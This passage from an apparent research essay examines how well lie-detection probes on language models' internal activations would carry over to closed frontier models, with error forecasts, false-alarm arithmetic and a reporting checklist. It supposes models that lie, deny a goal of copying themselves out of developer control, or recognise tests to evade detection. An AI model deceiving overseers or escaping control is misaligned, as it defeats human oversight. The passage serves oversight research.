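On the dense lines, the measured errors correspond to models of about 13B and 15B parameters, both closer on a log scale to the total parameter count than to the active count. Li also found that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's recall of facts better than active parameters do, explaining 67% of the variation compared with 41%.

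The total and active parameter counts could give very different forecasts for a closed model. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, extrapolating from 0.056 at 72B at Qwen2.5's rate gives an error of 0.032 with the total count and 0.067 with the active count. If the model's equivalent dense size lies about as far between the two counts as in Wu and Wei's examples, it would behave like a dense model of about 260 to 380 billion parameters, with an error near 0.04. This correction rests on only two models, and an outsider may know neither count.

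Post-training can raise or lower the forecast. In Qwen2.5, the post-trained models' probe errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those of the base models at 100,000 labels. With one million labels, the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that the line for Qwen3.5 base models gives at that size. Applying these ratios to a forecast of 0.032 gives a range of 0.019 to 0.037.

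These corrections also come from short statements that resemble the probe's training data. Post-training had the opposite effect for sycophantic lies in Llama, so the right correction depends on what the probe has to detect.

Long reasoning is a bigger gap in the evidence. Wu and Wei cut each text at 512 tokens for the CC++ probe. They also ran last-token probes on the reasoning model OLMo-3 32B Think and found an error of 0.062, compared with 0.072 for its base version. But those probes read the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The contrastive probe that Cooney and colleagues tested skips the reasoning and scores only the answer.

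At a fixed threshold, longer texts cause more false alarms because CC++ scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. Suppose that each stretch of 16 tokens in an honest text has an independent 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold. A text of 512 tokens has 32 stretches and causes a false alarm about 3% of the time. Reasoning of 16,000 tokens has 1,000 stretches and causes one 63% of the time. Neighbouring stretches aren't independent, so the true increase would be smaller. Still, a developer would probably need a higher threshold for long texts, and the probe would then miss more lies. Averaging over all tokens instead can dilute the signal from a short lie, as it did with attack requests in Gemini's long prompts.

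Cooney and colleagues also point out that frontier training may put more pressure on a model than researchers can apply in their tests. This pressure could change what a probe reads.

### Why a low probe error may not be enough

Even an accurate forecast of probe error says little about how many false alarms an overseer would face. Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is a lie and that the overseer uses Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe at its corrected true positive rate of 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 responses:

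- 100 are lies, and the probe flags about 73 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.
- The probe raises 1,072 flags in total, and 73 / 1,072, or about 7%, are lies.

The probe would still be useful as a filter. Someone who checked all 1,072 flagged responses would find 73 lies, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. But a flag alone would be poor grounds for concluding that the model had lied.

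Catching more lies would barely increase the share of flags that are correct. A probe that caught all 100 lies would still produce 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with the true positive rate still at 73.2%, would raise that share to 42%.

By the same arithmetic, choosing a series whose forecast is wrong by a factor of two would change how many lies the probe misses much more than how far an overseer can trust a flag. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, probes with errors of 0.020, 0.032 and 0.043 would catch 72%, 62% and 54% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. The share of flags that are lies would be 6.7%, 5.8% and 5.1%.

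Forecasting the share of lies missed at a very low false positive rate would be more useful. Wu and Wei refitted their laws to this measure for CC++ on four tasks, using a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the typical fit error was between 0.011 and 0.033. These results are encouraging, but measuring the share of missed lies at such low rates requires many honest examples. Half of the 36,000 examples in each test set are honest, so the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the 18 highest-scoring honest examples. An overseer could not use such a test set to set a threshold for a rate of one in 100,000.

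### What a study should report

Cooney and colleagues recommend writing out the argument from test results to a conclusion about a model's beliefs, listing each claim, piece of evidence and assumption separately. One of their example claims is that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The evidence includes the share of lies that a lie detector misses in tests. Two of the assumptions are that the detector misses the same share in deployment, and that the model didn't recognise the test and make its lies easier to detect.

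How strongly the detector's result supports the claim depends on the first assumption. Suppose an overseer starts with a 10% probability that a model has such a goal and is lying about it, and the detector doesn't flag the model's denial. With a true positive rate of 73.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, the probability falls to about 3%, which supports the claim. But the contrastive probe's balanced accuracy on trained denials was only 0.52. At a 1% false positive rate, this corresponds to catching 5% of lies, so the probability falls only to 9.6% and the result is almost worthless as evidence.

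Before claiming that a result extends to a closed model, a study should therefore report:

1. **The exact claim.** It should name the closed models it means and what should carry over to them. Trott distinguishes, for example, between finding the same function in another model and finding it at the same depth. The best layer for detecting evaluation awareness moved as Qwen2.5 models grew, so a claim about the signal's existence would not have been a claim about its location.
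2. **Results for every model.** A correlation or a smoothed line hides the scatter that determines how wide a forecast must be. The study should give total and active parameters for mixture-of-experts models, and the version of any capability index.
3. **The range of sizes.** In Qwen2.5, the slope settled only after the fit covered about four sizes and a tenfold range. A study with a narrower range can report a direction but has little basis for a numerical forecast.
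4. **A prediction for a held-out model.** The jump should be at least as long, in doublings, as the one to the closed model. The researchers should record the prediction before measuring the result and compare it with a forecast of no change.
5. **A forecast range.** It should cover several model series and the closed model's unknown size, as well as the statistical error of one fitted line.
6. **Tests of the known differences.** These include base and post-trained versions of the same model, long reasoning and text that the model wrote itself. A study that skips one of these should list it as an assumption.
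7. **Evidence for the labels.** For lies, this means showing that the model held the contrary belief when it answered, and stating which lies the method of verification would leave out.
8. **Performance at a usable threshold.** The study should give the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, the number of honest responses behind that rate, and the share of flags that would be lies at a stated frequency of lying.
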